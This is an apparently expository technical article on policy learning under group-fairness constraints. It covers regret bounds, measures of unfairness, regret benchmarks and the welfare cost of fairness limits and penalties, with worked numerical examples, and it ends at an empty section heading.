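# Regret bounds for policy learning under group-fairness constraints, and the cost of fairness

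## Policy learning, regret and group fairness

Policy learning, an area of statistics and econometrics, uses data on past treatments and outcomes to choose a rule for whom to treat. The treatment might be, for example, a drug or a place on a job-training course. A policy is any rule that maps a person's observed characteristics to a treatment or a probability of treatment. Its welfare is the average outcome the population would have under it, and the usual aim is to find a policy with high welfare.

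A policy learned from a finite sample will usually fall short of the best one. Regret measures this shortfall as the welfare of a stated benchmark policy minus the welfare of the learned policy. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of the econometric side of the field, traces the modern work to a 2004 paper by the economist Charles Manski. Manski judged methods by their worst-case regret, which is the largest expected regret over all the populations that the researcher's assumptions allow. A guarantee on worst-case regret applies to the method before any data arrive, so it does not measure how good the policy learned from a particular sample is.

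Maximizing average welfare can mean treating groups very differently. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, give the example of an employment office that chooses between computer courses and vocational training. If women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from computer courses, the policy with the highest expected employment sends all the women to vocational training and all the men to computer courses. Dropping sex from the data does not necessarily prevent this, since other characteristics may correlate with it. A group-fairness constraint instead limits some measured difference between the groups. Two separate questions are how much this limit reduces average welfare and how closely a policy learned from a sample can satisfy it.

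### Potential outcomes and welfare

Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, and nobody ever observes both. A record in the data consists of covariates X (age, test scores, employment history), a group S equal to 0 or 1, the treatment D that the person actually received, and the outcome Y that followed. The sample holds n such records. The treatment effect is the expected difference between the potential outcomes for people with given characteristics:

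τ(x, s) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, S = s].

Researchers rely on two assumptions to recover τ from the records. Unconfoundedness means that among people with the same X and S, the treatment they received was independent of their potential outcomes. A randomized experiment ensures this, but no test can confirm it in observational data, where it is often the weakest assumption. Overlap means that the propensity score e(x, s), which is the probability of treatment in the data given X = x and S = s, stays between κ and 1 − κ for some positive κ, so that every kind of person appears both with and without the treatment.

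The welfare of a policy π is then

W(π) = E[π·Y(1) + (1 − π)·Y(0)] = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X, S)·τ(X, S)].

Only the last term depends on the policy. It adds up the effects τ on the people the policy treats, so the best unrestricted policy treats everyone with τ above 0 and nobody with τ below 0. Treating people with τ equal to 0 doesn't change the sum. If the treatment costs money, the analyst subtracts the cost from Y(1) beforehand.

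Policies are usually restricted, though. Law or administrative habit may require a rule that a caseworker can apply by hand, so the learner picks from a policy class Π, such as shallow decision trees or linear thresholds on an eligibility score. The best policy in Π can have much lower welfare than the rule "treat if τ > 0". Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2018), in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, call this difference approximation error, as distinct from the estimation error that comes from having only n records. Most regret bounds use the best policy in Π as their benchmark, so they cover only estimation error, and regret can be tiny even when Π contains no good policy.

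### Estimating welfare from past data

To compare policies, the learner needs an estimate Ŵ(π) for each one, including policies that nobody has ever applied. Inverse-probability weighting provides it when the propensity score is known. The learner keeps the people whose actual treatment agrees with what π would have assigned, and weights each by one over the probability of that treatment:

Ŵ(π) = (1/n) Σ [ π·Y·D/e + (1 − π)·Y·(1 − D)/(1 − e) ],

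where the sum runs over the n records and π and e take their values at each person's X and S. If people of a certain kind had a one-in-four chance of treatment, each treated person of that kind counts four times and so stands in for the three who went untreated. Under unconfoundedness and overlap the average is right in expectation. Small propensities make it noisy.

Empirical welfare maximization chooses the policy in Π with the largest Ŵ(π). Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) set out the method in *Who Should Be Treated?* and applied it to experimental data from the National Job Training Partnership Act study, a trial of training programmes in the United States. They noticed that in a finite sample, adding the same constant to every outcome can change which policy the weighted version selects, although it should make no difference. An analyst could therefore change the result by recoding Y. To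 prevent this, they subtract the sample mean from the outcomes first.

In observational data the propensity score is unknown, and errors in estimating it feed straight into Ŵ. Doubly robust scores soften this. For each person the learner computes

Γ = m₁ − m₀ + [(D − e) / (e(1 − e))]·(Y − m_D),

where m₁ and m₀ are predictions of the outcome with and without treatment, m_D is the prediction for the treatment the person actually had, and e is now an estimate. The first two terms are the outcome model's guess at the effect. The remainder takes the model's error on the observed outcome and reweights it. If the outcome model is correct, those errors average to zero whatever e is; if e is correct, the reweighted errors cancel the outcome model's bias. When both are somewhat wrong, the bias that remains is roughly the product of the two errors, which is much smaller than either. The estimated welfare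 gain of a policy over treating nobody is the sample average of π·Γ.

Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, built policy learning on these scores. Because flexible machine-learning methods can overfit their training data, they fit the two models by cross-fitting, which divides the data into folds and computes each person's score from models trained on the other folds. Their accuracy condition applies to the product of the two models' errors, so a more accurate treatment model can compensate for a less accurate outcome model, or the reverse. For example, it is enough for both root-mean-square errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), a far slower rate than the n^(−1/2) of a correct parametric model.

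### Why regret is of order √(v/n)

The core of the argument takes three lines. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest estimated welfare and π′ any other policy in the class. Then

W(π′) − W(π̂) = [W(π′) − Ŵ(π′)] + [Ŵ(π′) − Ŵ(π̂)] + [Ŵ(π̂) − W(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ maximizes Ŵ. Each outer bracket is an estimation error for a single policy, so neither exceeds the largest error anywhere in the class. Taking π′ to be the best policy in Π gives

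regret ≤ 2 × (largest value of |Ŵ(π) − W(π)| over π in Π).

The learner only needs to estimate average welfare about equally well for all candidate policies at once, which does not require a good estimate of τ itself.

For one fixed policy, Ŵ is an average of n bounded terms and errs by about 1/√n. The largest error over many policies is bigger because some will look good by luck. How much bigger depends on how many truly different policies the class contains, which the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures. The VC dimension v is the size of the largest set of people that the class can split into treated and untreated in every possible way. Rules that treat everyone on one side of a cut-off on a single covariate have v = 2, because they can produce any split of two people but can never treat only the middle person of three. Linear scores in d covariates have v = d + 1. For decision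 trees, the complexity grows roughly as 2 to the power of the depth.

On any sample of n people, a class with finite v can produce only about n^v distinct assignments, even if it contains infinitely many policies, so the largest error stays of order √(v/n). With known propensities, Kitagawa and Tetenov proved that expected regret is at most C·(M/κ)·√(v/n), where M is the width of the range of outcomes, κ is the overlap constant and C is a number that does not depend on the population. Halving this bound takes four times the data, as does keeping it unchanged when v quadruples. They also proved that no method can beat this rate uniformly. Once n reaches 16v, every method has expected regret of at least about 0.03·M·√(v/n) on some population. Such bounds are better guides to how regret scales than to how large it will be. For v = 3, n = 10,000 and an outcome between 0 and 1, the lower bound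 is only about 0.0005.

When the propensities are unknown, Kitagawa and Tetenov's regret bound shrinks only as fast as the propensities can be estimated. Athey and Wager recovered the √(v/n) rate with doubly robust scores, but their result holds only for large enough n.

Some limit on the policy class is necessary. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan discuss rules for awarding scholarships in which the required grade can be any increasing function of parental income. This class has infinite VC dimension, and with continuous covariates and no further assumptions, no method achieves any uniform rate over it. Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that with no restriction on the class, ignoring the data and tossing a coin for each person minimizes worst-case regret.

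Regret can also shrink faster than √(v/n) when few people have τ close to 0, where its sign is hard to learn. A margin condition formalizes this by requiring that the share of people with |τ| ≤ t be at most (t/η)^α for small t. If the rule "treat if τ > 0" also belongs to Π, Kitagawa and Tetenov showed that regret is of order (v/n)^((1+α)/(2+α)). When τ is smoothly distributed, α = 1 and regret shrinks at the rate n^(−2/3). The rate approaches 1/n if nobody has an effect near zero, and returns to n^(−1/2) as α falls to 0.

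### Measures of unfairness

An unfairness measure Δ(π) assigns a number to each policy π. A fairness constraint requires Δ(π) ≤ δ, where δ is the slack. Three measures are common in the literature.

The treatment-rate gap, known as demographic disparity in classification, compares the groups' chances of treatment:

Δ(π) = | E[π | S = 1] − E[π | S = 0] |.

*Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023) uses this type of constraint, with a tolerance δ, and describes the notion as intuitive and common among people who run high-stakes allocation systems.

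Equal opportunity compares treatment rates only among people who would benefit:

Δ(π) = | E[π | τ > 0, S = 1] − E[π | τ > 0, S = 0] |.

The welfare gap compares what the groups gain. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, define the welfare of group s as W_s(π) = E[π·τ | S = s], its average gain over receiving no treatment, and the gap is

Δ(π) = | W_1(π) − W_0(π) |.

Overall welfare is E[Y(0)] + p_0·W_0(π) + p_1·W_1(π), where p_s is the share of group s. Because W_s measures only gains, a zero welfare gap leaves any inequality that existed before treatment unchanged.

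A hypothetical example shows how much the measures can differ. A training course raises the chance of finding work by 20 percentage points for people of type A and lowers it by 5 points for people of type B, because it only takes time away from their job search. Groups 0 and 1 are the same size, and type A makes up 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1.

| Policy | Treatment rates, groups 0 and 1 | Treatment-rate gap | Equal-opportunity gap | Gains in points, groups 0 and 1 | Welfare gap in points | Average gain |
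|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat type A only | 60%, 30% | 0.30 | 0 | 12, 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Treat type A, and 3 in 7 of group 1's type B | 60%, 60% | 0 | 0 | 12, 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.25 |
| Treat half of group 0's type A and all of group 1's | 30%, 30% | 0 | 0.50 | 6, 6 | 0 | 6 |

The unconstrained optimum is to treat only type A. This policy is group-blind, meaning that it does not use S, and it satisfies equal opportunity but leaves a treatment-rate gap of 30 points. The policy in the middle row equalizes treatment rates with the smallest loss of welfare, but it widens the welfare gap because it extends the course to people in group 1 whom the course harms. The last policy closes the welfare gap by withholding the course from half of those in group 0 who would benefit, which does nothing for group 1.

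The conflict does not depend on these numbers. *Fairness in Contextual Resource Allocation Systems* (2022) contains a proof that parity in allocation, conditional on people's baseline outcomes, and parity in outcomes hold together only under a special condition. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, studied a stricter demand, that people with the same X should have the same treatment probability and also the same expected outcome whatever their group. A policy meeting both demands exists only if, at every value of X, neither group is strictly ahead both with and without the treatment. (They use the name "equal opportunity" for this sameness at equal X, so the term needs care from one paper to the next.)

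The measures also differ in the data they require. Estimating the treatment-rate gap takes only X and S, because the learner can apply the policy to the sample and compute the share treated in each group without fitting a model. Estimating the welfare gap also takes outcomes and treatments. The usual estimate averages doubly robust scores within each group, so it is noisy when a group is small.

Equal opportunity is the most demanding. In the form above, it requires knowing the sign of τ for each kind of person, which is hardest to learn where τ is near zero. *Fair and Robust Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Policy Learning* (Kim and Zubizarreta, 2023), which also singles out people with τ > 0 in one of its constraints, uses a margin condition for this reason. τ is also an average over people who look alike, so it does not show which individuals benefit. In *Assessing Disparate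 Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, Kallus and Zhou (2019) considered success-or-failure outcomes and defined the people who benefit as individuals with Y(1) > Y(0). They proved that the treatment rate among such individuals generally cannot be determined, even from a perfect experiment of unlimited size. Suppose 50% of a group succeed without the treatment and 70% with it. The data would look the same whether the treatment helps 20% and harms nobody or helps 50% and harms 30%. If we assume that the treatment never harms anyone, the rate becomes E[π·τ | S = s] / E[τ | S = s], which a learner can estimate. That assumption is plausible for many benefits and services, but it cannot be established from the data.

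### Benchmarks for regret

Under a fairness constraint, "regret" can refer to any of three comparisons, and bounds for one do not apply to the others.

Regret against the best unconstrained policy in the class, π*, splits into two parts. Write V(δ) for the highest welfare attainable in the class with unfairness at most δ. Then

W(π*) − W(π̂) = [W(π*) − V(δ)] + [V(δ) − W(π̂)].

The first bracket is the cost of fairness, a property of the population that more data does not reduce. In the training example, with the treatment-rate gap as the measure and δ = 0, it is 9 − 8.25 = 0.75 points. A bound against the unconstrained optimum therefore cannot shrink to zero unless this cost is zero or δ is loosened as n grows.

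Regret against the best policy with unfairness at most δ equals the second bracket alone. This regret isolates the difficulty of learning, and that policy is the natural benchmark when a law or regulator sets δ.

Viviano and Bradic instead compare the learned policy with the least unfair Pareto-efficient policy, where a policy is Pareto-efficient if no group's welfare can rise without another's falling. Their regret is Δ(π̂) minus the unfairness of that benchmark policy, so it is measured in units of unfairness. In the training example, if policies may use both type and group, treating only type A gives each group the highest welfare it can have, so it is the only Pareto-efficient policy. The benchmark is then its treatment-rate gap of 0.30. A learner that returned this policy would have zero regret by this measure but would exceed a limit of δ = 0.10 by 0.20.

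Unlike ordinary regret, regret against V(δ) can be negative. With a fixed class Π, the learner and the benchmark choose from the same set of policies, so the learner can never do better. Athey and Wager remark that limits on treatment rates among subgroups only shrink Π and leave their regret bound intact. This holds if the learner can tell exactly which policies satisfy the limit, which for treatment rates means knowing how X and S are distributed in the population. Usually the learner has only the sample, so it may choose a policy that exceeds the limit. Kitagawa and Tetenov face the same problem with capacity limits, because when the distribution of X is unknown, a learned policy may assign the treatment to more people than there are places. They assume that the places are then allocated by lottery among those assigned, and they count the resulting loss in welfare. Fairness limits usually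 come with no such rule for what happens when a policy exceeds them.

In the training example with the treatment-rate gap and δ = 0.10, the best policy within the limit treats all of type A and enough of group 1's type B to raise that group's treatment rate to 50%, for an average gain of 8.5 points. Now suppose the learner has the exact effects, but type A makes up 55% of group 0 and 35% of group 1 in its sample, while the true shares are 60% and 30%. In the sample, treating only type A leaves a gap of 0.20, and also treating about 15% of group 1's type B reduces it to the permitted 0.10. In the population, the same policy treats 60% of group 0 and about 41% of group 1, so the true gap is 0.19 and the average gain is 8.73 points. Regret is 8.5 − 8.73 = −0.23 points. It is negative because the policy exceeds the fairness limit, with a violation (unfairness in excess of δ) of 0.09.

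There is a limit to how far below zero regret can go. A policy with unfairness δ + b can have welfare of at most V(δ + b), by the definition of V, so

V(δ) − W(π̂) ≥ −[V(δ + b) − V(δ)].

The apparent gain is at most the welfare that b units of extra slack would add. For small b, this is about b times the multiplier, which is the welfare gained per unit of slack. In the example, the multiplier is 2.5 points per unit, and 2.5 × 0.09 rounds to the same 0.23.

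An upper bound on regret is therefore not enough to show that a learner satisfies the fairness constraint. A learner that ignored the limit and treated only type A would have regret of −0.5 points against V(0.10), which meets any such bound, but its violation would be 0.20. The guarantee must also bound the violation, with high probability and at a stated rate in n. Bian and colleagues use as their benchmark the highest-welfare policy among those that no other policy matches or beats on two unfairness measures at once. The learner has to estimate this set of policies, so regret can again be negative. Bian and colleagues bound the absolute value of regret, with one term for the error in estimated welfare and another for the distance between the estimated and true sets of policies.

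## The cost of a fairness limit or penalty when the population is known

Suppose the learner knows the population exactly, including the effect τ for every kind of person, so the only loss is the cost of fairness. Unless stated otherwise, the policy may use both X and S, may treat people with any probability between 0 and 1, and faces no restriction besides the fairness limit or penalty. Welfare is the gain over treating nobody.

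### Group-specific thresholds

Let group 1 be the group that the unconstrained policy treats more often. The best policy with a treatment-rate gap of at most δ maximizes E[π·τ] subject to

E[π | S = 1] − E[π | S = 0] ≤ δ.

The Lagrangian method puts a price λ ≥ 0 on the gap and maximizes

L(π) = E[π·τ] − λ·(E[π | S = 1] − E[π | S = 0] − δ).

Group 1's treatment rate equals E[π·1{S = 1}]/p_1, where 1{S = 1} is 1 for members of group 1 and 0 for everyone else. Group 0's rate has the same form. Substituting both gives

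L(π) = E[ π·(τ − λ·1{S = 1}/p_1 + λ·1{S = 0}/p_0) ] + λδ.

Because π can be chosen separately for each kind of person, L is largest when everyone for whom the inner bracket is positive is treated and nobody for whom it is negative is. This means treating people in group 1 with τ > λ/p_1 and people in group 0 with τ > −λ/p_0. Some members of group 1 who would benefit slightly from treatment therefore don't get it, and some members of group 0 get a treatment that harms them slightly.

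The group shares appear because the constraint is on treatment rates. In a population of N people, treating one more member of group 1 raises that group's rate by 1/(N·p_1). Treating one more person therefore changes the gap more in a small group than in a large one, and the small group's threshold shifts more.

Raising λ lowers group 1's rate and raises group 0's, so the right λ is the smallest one at which the gap shrinks to δ. If the unconstrained gap is already below δ, the right λ is zero. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (Cerulli, 2026) gives the full argument for a related problem with a budget and a minimum share of people to treat. The argument requires randomized policies, which make the set of policies convex, and at least one policy that strictly satisfies the constraints (the Slater condition). The best policy at the right multipliers then has the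 same welfare as the best policy under the constraints. For a fairness limit with δ above 0, treating nobody always meets the Slater condition because its gap is zero.

Randomization matters in practice only when many people are exactly at a threshold. In the training-course example, the multiplier was 2.5 points and each group made up half the population, so the threshold for group 1, the less-treated group, is −2.5/0.5 = −5 points, which equals the course's effect on type B. Treating these people doesn't change the value of the Lagrangian, so the limit alone determines how many of them get a place.

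These thresholds come from the literature on classification. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied rules for detaining defendants before trial. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk of violent crime exceeds a single cut-off. If the rule must detain the same share of each group, the best rule detains the riskiest defendants in each, which generally requires a different cut-off for each group. They saw this as a conflict between two ideas of equality, detaining the same share of each group and holding everyone to the same cut-off regardless of race.

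Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, derived the thresholds for approximate parity and also treated classifiers that cannot use the group. In the present notation, their group-blind rule treats a person with characteristics x if

τ(x) > λ·[ P(S = 1 | x)/p_1 − P(S = 0 | x)/p_0 ].

The threshold now rises with the probability that the person belongs to group 1. Members of group 0 who resemble typical members of group 1 also face the higher threshold, so the correction is partly misdirected. At any given δ, the group-blind policy's welfare is at most that of the policy that uses S.

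Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban's *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity* (2024) gives the thresholds for plain accuracy as 1/2 + λ/(2p_1) and 1/2 − λ/(2p_0), applied to the probability η that the true label is positive. This is the same rule with τ = 2η − 1, the change in expected accuracy from predicting "positive" instead of "negative".

### Why V(δ) is concave and its slope is λ

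V(δ), the highest welfare attainable with slack δ, cannot fall as δ grows, because a looser limit admits every policy that a tighter one admits. With randomized policies, V is also concave. A mixture that treats each person according to the best policy for slack δ_a with probability q, and the best policy for slack δ_b otherwise, has welfare q·V(δ_a) + (1 − q)·V(δ_b) and a gap of at most q·δ_a + (1 − q)·δ_b. The best policy at that intermediate slack does at least as well, so V is concave by definition. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses the same argument for trade-offs between profit and social welfare.

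The argument works for any measure that is the absolute value of a linear function of π, so it also covers equal opportunity and the welfare gap. Menon and Williamson caution that their own convexity proof does not extend to the ratio of the two treatment rates, which some regulators use instead of the difference.

To see that the slope of V is λ, let π_δ be the best policy with slack δ. It maximizes W(π) − λ·(gap of π) over all policies, and its own gap equals δ whenever λ is positive. So no policy with a gap of at most δ′ can have welfare above

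V(δ) + λ·(δ′ − δ).

This is a straight line with slope λ that lies on or above the whole curve V and touches it at δ. If V is smooth at δ, λ must equal its slope there, so λ is the multiplier. If V has a kink at δ, the same policy is optimal for a range of values of λ.

### An example with uniform effects

Suppose the two groups are equal in size. In group 1, τ is uniform on (−0.4, 0.6), and in group 0 it is uniform on (−0.6, 0.4). The unconstrained policy treats everyone with τ > 0, which is 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0, so the gap in treatment rates is 0.2. Group 1 gains 0.6²/2 = 0.18 per member and group 0 gains 0.4²/2 = 0.08, for an average of 0.13.

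With p_0 = p_1 = 1/2, the thresholds under a limit are 2λ and −2λ. The treatment rates become 0.6 − 2λ and 0.4 + 2λ, and the gap is 0.2 − 4λ. Setting this equal to δ gives λ = (0.2 − δ)/4. Group 1 loses the benefits of people with τ between 0 and 2λ, which come to (2λ)²/2 = 2λ² per member. Group 0 takes on harms of the same size. The average loss is therefore 2λ², or

V(0.2) − V(δ) = (0.2 − δ)²/8.

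The derivative of V is (0.2 − δ)/4, which is λ again.

| Slack δ | Multiplier λ | Thresholds, groups 1 and 0 | Treatment rates, groups 1 and 0 | Welfare | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0, 0 | 60%, 40% | 0.13000 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0.0125 | 0.025, −0.025 | 57.5%, 42.5% | 0.12969 | 0.00031 |
| 0.10 | 0.0250 | 0.050, −0.050 | 55%, 45% | 0.12875 | 0.00125 |
| 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.075, −0.075 | 52.5%, 47.5% | 0.12719 | 0.00281 |
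| 0 | 0.0500 | 0.100, −0.100 | 50%, 50% | 0.12500 | 0.00500 |

Halving the gap lowers welfare by 0.00125, about 1%, and closing it lowers welfare by 0.005, about 4%. Closing the second half of the gap therefore loses three times as much welfare as closing the first. The welfare loss from a limit is the sum of |τ| over the people whose treatment it changes, and the first people whose treatment changes have effects close to zero.

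The same calculation works approximately for any smooth distribution of effects. Write f_s for the density of τ at zero in group s. Reducing the gap by a small amount r costs about

r² / [ 2·(f_1/p_1 + f_0/p_0) ].

A fairness limit lowers welfare only slightly when many people have treatment effects near zero, and much more when few do. Populations with few effects near zero are also the ones where, under the margin condition, regret shrinks fastest. In the training example, nobody had an effect between −5 and 20 points, so even the first reductions in the gap lowered welfare by 2.5 points per unit.

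Unequal group sizes also lower the cost. If group 1 is only 10% of the population and effects are uniform as before, closing the gap costs 0.0018 out of 0.09, or 2%. Nearly all the adjustment falls on the minority. Its threshold rises to 0.18 and its treatment rate drops from 60% to 42%, while the majority's rate rises only from 40% to 42%.

### Who bears the cost

With equal group sizes, closing the gap in treatment rates leaves both groups worse off. Group 1's average gain falls from 0.18 to 0.175 and group 0's from 0.08 to 0.075, so the welfare gap stays at 0.10. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) makes the same point with diabetes screening. Screening is worthwhile for patients whose risk exceeds 1.5%. About 85% of people are above that cut-off, but the share differs across racial and ethnic groups. Screening the riskiest 85% of every group instead would miss some patients above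 the cut-off in high-risk groups and include some below it in low-risk groups.

This changes if places are scarce, for example if there are only enough for 30% of the population. The unconstrained policy then treats everyone with τ > 0.2, which is 40% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, and yields 0.11 on average. Equal rates of 30% require thresholds of 0.3 for group 1 and 0.1 for group 0. The cost is again 0.005, but now everyone treated still benefits. The limit moves places from group 1 to group 0, so group 0 gains 0.015 per member and group 1 loses 0.025. Whether a treatment-rate limit helps the less-treated group can therefore depend on whether capacity binds.

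The welfare loss also depends heavily on the measure of unfairness. Under a limit on the welfare gap, the Lagrangian multiplies group 1's effects by 1 − λ/p_1 and group 0's by 1 + λ/p_0. Multiplying τ by a positive number does not change its sign, so the policy stays the same until λ reaches p_1. At that point group 1's effects have zero weight, and the policy starts withholding treatment from people in group 1 who would gain from it. Each unit by which this narrows the gap lowers average welfare by p_1 units, and group 0, which was behind, gains nothing, as in the training example. In the uniform example, closing the welfare gap of 0.10 lowers average welfare by 0.05, or 38%, compared with 4% for equalizing treatment rates.

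### Penalties instead of limits

Instead of setting a limit, a learner may subtract a penalty and maximize W(π) − λ·Δ(π). By the Lagrangian argument, this gives the same thresholds as before. Rolf and colleagues interpret this in terms of hidden welfare weights. A parity limit acts as if treating a member of the disadvantaged group added extra welfare and treating a member of the advantaged group subtracted some. These weights have more influence as the limit tightens.

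In the uniform example, a penalty of λ times the absolute gap leaves a gap of 0.2 − 4λ, which reaches zero at λ = 0.05. Larger weights have no further effect, because a gap in the opposite direction would also be penalized. A penalty on the signed difference would keep shifting the rates past equality. At λ = 0.06, it would put group 1's rate four percentage points below group 0's.

A penalty on the squared gap behaves differently, because its marginal price, 2λ times the gap, vanishes as the gap closes. Setting this price equal to the slope of V gives

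gap = 0.2 / (1 + 8λ).

With a squared penalty, a weight of 0.125 halves the gap, but shrinking it to 0.01 requires a weight of about 2.4, and no finite weight closes it. Squaring has an advantage where V is a straight line, as in the training example, because a suitable weight gives an intermediate gap. For example, a weight of 12.5 gives a gap of 0.10. An absolute penalty with a weight below 2.5 leaves the whole gap of 0.30, one above 2.5 closes it, and at exactly 2.5 every gap from 0 to 0.30 is equally good.

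With the population known and V smooth and strictly concave, a limit and an absolute penalty can each reproduce the other. If the population then changes, a limit keeps the gap fixed and lets the cost of fairness vary, while a penalty keeps fixed how much of the outcome the decision-maker will give up for the next unit of fairness and lets the gap vary. A limit is also easier for an outsider to interpret. A slack of 0.10 means ten percentage points in any programme, but λ is in the units of the outcome, so recording earnings in cents instead of dollars multiplies the required λ by 100.

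### When no penalty reproduces the limit

The equivalence rests on concavity, which can fail when the policy class is restricted. Averaging two shallow decision trees does not generally give another shallow tree. Suppose the learner may choose only among three deterministic policies:

| Policy | Welfare | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.90 | 0 |

A limit of 0.15 selects B, but no penalty weight does. B beats A only if the weight exceeds 0.07/0.15 ≈ 0.47, and beats C only if the weight is below 0.03/0.15 = 0.20. The penalized learner picks A for weights below one third and C for weights above it.

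If the learner may mix policies, a lottery between A and C is better than B. Using A for a random half of people and C for the rest gives welfare of 0.95, more than B gives, at the same expected gap of 0.15. The lottery should be run separately for each person, because a single coin toss for the whole population would have the same expected gap but an actual gap of 0.30 half the time. The penalty therefore fails only where such lotteries are not allowed, and administrative rules may well forbid them. Even without a lottery, a penalty on the squared gap selects B for any weight between about 1.04 and 1.33.

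Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* against using fixed penalties to enforce firm requirements in deep learning, where problems are rarely convex. In their example, the learner minimizes cos(x) on the interval from 0 to π/2 while keeping sin(x) below a given level. Any penalty weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, which violates the requirement, and any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, which satisfies it far more strictly than necessary. More generally, minimizing a weighted sum can reach only the points of a trade-off curve that lie on its convex envelope, the boundary of what mixtures of solutions can achieve.

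Critics of penalties also object that tuning the weights takes repeated trials, each requiring a full training run. They raise a further objection about accountability, because lowering a weight can look like routine tuning, whereas raising the limit δ visibly relaxes a requirement. This objection holds even in convex problems. They accept penalties where fairness is one preference among several.

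Their critique does not apply to penalties on violations, λ·max(Δ(π) − δ, 0), which count only unfairness above the limit. According to *Stochastic Compositional Optimization via Hybrid Momentum Frank–Wolfe* (2026), in convex problems with an attained multiplier, any weight above the largest multiplier gives exactly the constrained solution. In the uniform example with δ = 0.10, any weight above 0.025 does so, and the learner doesn't need to know the multiplier precisely. *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations* (2026) considers a choice among finitely many policies with a minimum performance for every subpopulation. A penalty on shortfalls below this minimum recovers the hard constraint as the penalty's weight grows. The same method works for A, B and C, where a penalty on only the gap above 0.15 selects B once the weight exceeds 0.47.

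### When fairness costs nothing

The cost is zero whenever the unconstrained optimum satisfies the limit, as *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) states for classification. With an unrestricted policy class, the optimum satisfies a limit of δ on the treatment-rate gap when the groups' shares of people with τ > 0 differ by no more than δ. If some people have τ = 0, treating them does not change the policy's value, so the cost is zero as long as some way of assigning treatment among them brings the gap within the limit.

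Two groups can have the same average treatment effect and still be treated at different rates under the best policy. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example of two hypothetical populations with the same average risk but different tails, so that a single cut-off produces different detention rates. Similarly, if the treatment effect τ is uniform on (−0.4, 0.6) in one group and on (0, 0.2) in another, both groups average 0.1, but the best policy treats 60% of the first group and everyone in the second.

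Menon and Williamson relate the zero-cost region to how closely the outcome and group membership are aligned. When the characteristics that predict a good outcome are weak predictors of group membership, the unconstrained classifier is already nearly fair, and only a very strict limit binds.

Equal opportunity among people with τ > 0 never lowers the optimal value in an unrestricted class without a capacity limit, because the unconstrained optimal policy already treats all of them. The classification version can lower it, because it compares people whose true label is positive, and even the best classifier misses some of them. A Lipschitz constraint, which requires similar people to have similar treatment probabilities, lowers the value in a different way, by ruling out sharp thresholds.

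### The worst case

A limit of δ on the treatment-rate gap costs at most a fraction 1 − δ of the unconstrained welfare gain. If the unconstrained optimum has a gap g > δ, multiplying every treatment probability by δ/g gives a policy that meets the limit and keeps δ/g of the gain. The relative cost is therefore at most 1 − δ/g, which is no more than 1 − δ because g cannot exceed 1. Some populations reach this bound. If treatment helps everyone in group 1 by one unit and harms everyone in an equally large group 0 by one unit, average welfare is half the gap, and a limit of δ keeps only a fraction δ of the unconstrained gain. Such populations are extreme. In the uniform example with δ = 0.10, the bound 1 − δ/g is 50%, but the actual loss is 1%.

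Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, prove a similar result for a different notion of fairness. In their model, a decision-maker such as a lender selects people by a one-dimensional score, and higher scores mean a higher chance of success. A success earns the lender a profit and raises the person's score, while a failure causes a loss and lowers it. The scores of people who aren't selected don't change. The fairness constraint requires the groups' mean scores after selection to differ by at most δ, but doesn't limit differences in selection rates. The price of fairness is the share of the lender's utility that the best fair policy loses, in the worst case over all populations in the model. In a single round it is at least 1 − O(δ), so it approaches 1 as δ approaches 0.

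A population of the kind they use in the proof shows why. Everyone in group 1 has the same score and is certain to succeed. Everyone in group 0 has a slightly lower score and succeeds half the time, so that selecting them yields no profit and leaves their mean score unchanged. Without the constraint the lender selects all of group 1. But each success widens the gap in scores, and nothing the lender can do raises group 0's mean to match. If a success adds 0.5 to a score, a limit of 0.05 allows the lender to select at most one in ten members of group 1, and at least 90% of the profit disappears. (The proof's own figures give group 0 a success rate of about 52%, which lets its mean rise a little and keeps the price in that instance near 95%. Making the profit from a success equal to the loss from a failure, as here, removes the discrepancy.)

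The ratio approaches 1 because all the profit comes from group 1, every profitable selection widens the measured gap, and group 0 cannot close that gap within one round. A treatment-rate limit would cost this lender nothing, because the lender could equalize the rates by selecting everyone, and lending to group 0 breaks even.

Jabbari and Wang also show that the price can be high when the groups' score distributions are nearly identical, provided the lender never selects people who would, on average, both lose it money and see their scores fall. In that construction, all the profit comes from a small fraction ε of group 1. Selecting those people moves the group's mean by no more than about ε, so δ must be much smaller than ε for the limit to have much effect. The price is lower if group 0 has enough profitable candidates that selecting them brings its mean score within the limit.

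Over many rounds, the conclusion can reverse. Scores in the model have a ceiling, and a lender who keeps selecting people whose scores rise on average moves both groups towards it, so the gap between them closes while profits grow. Jabbari and Wang prove that, under further assumptions, the fairness limit then costs the lender little or nothing. These assumptions include either very low failure rates or several trials per person before each score update, and δ must be large enough to absorb the differences due to people the lender never selects. In their simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, such a policy earned more in total than one that maximized immediate profit. The long-run result assumes that scores respond to selection and then stop rising, which is more natural for credit histories than for a one-off medical treatment.

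### Trade-off curves from noisy scores

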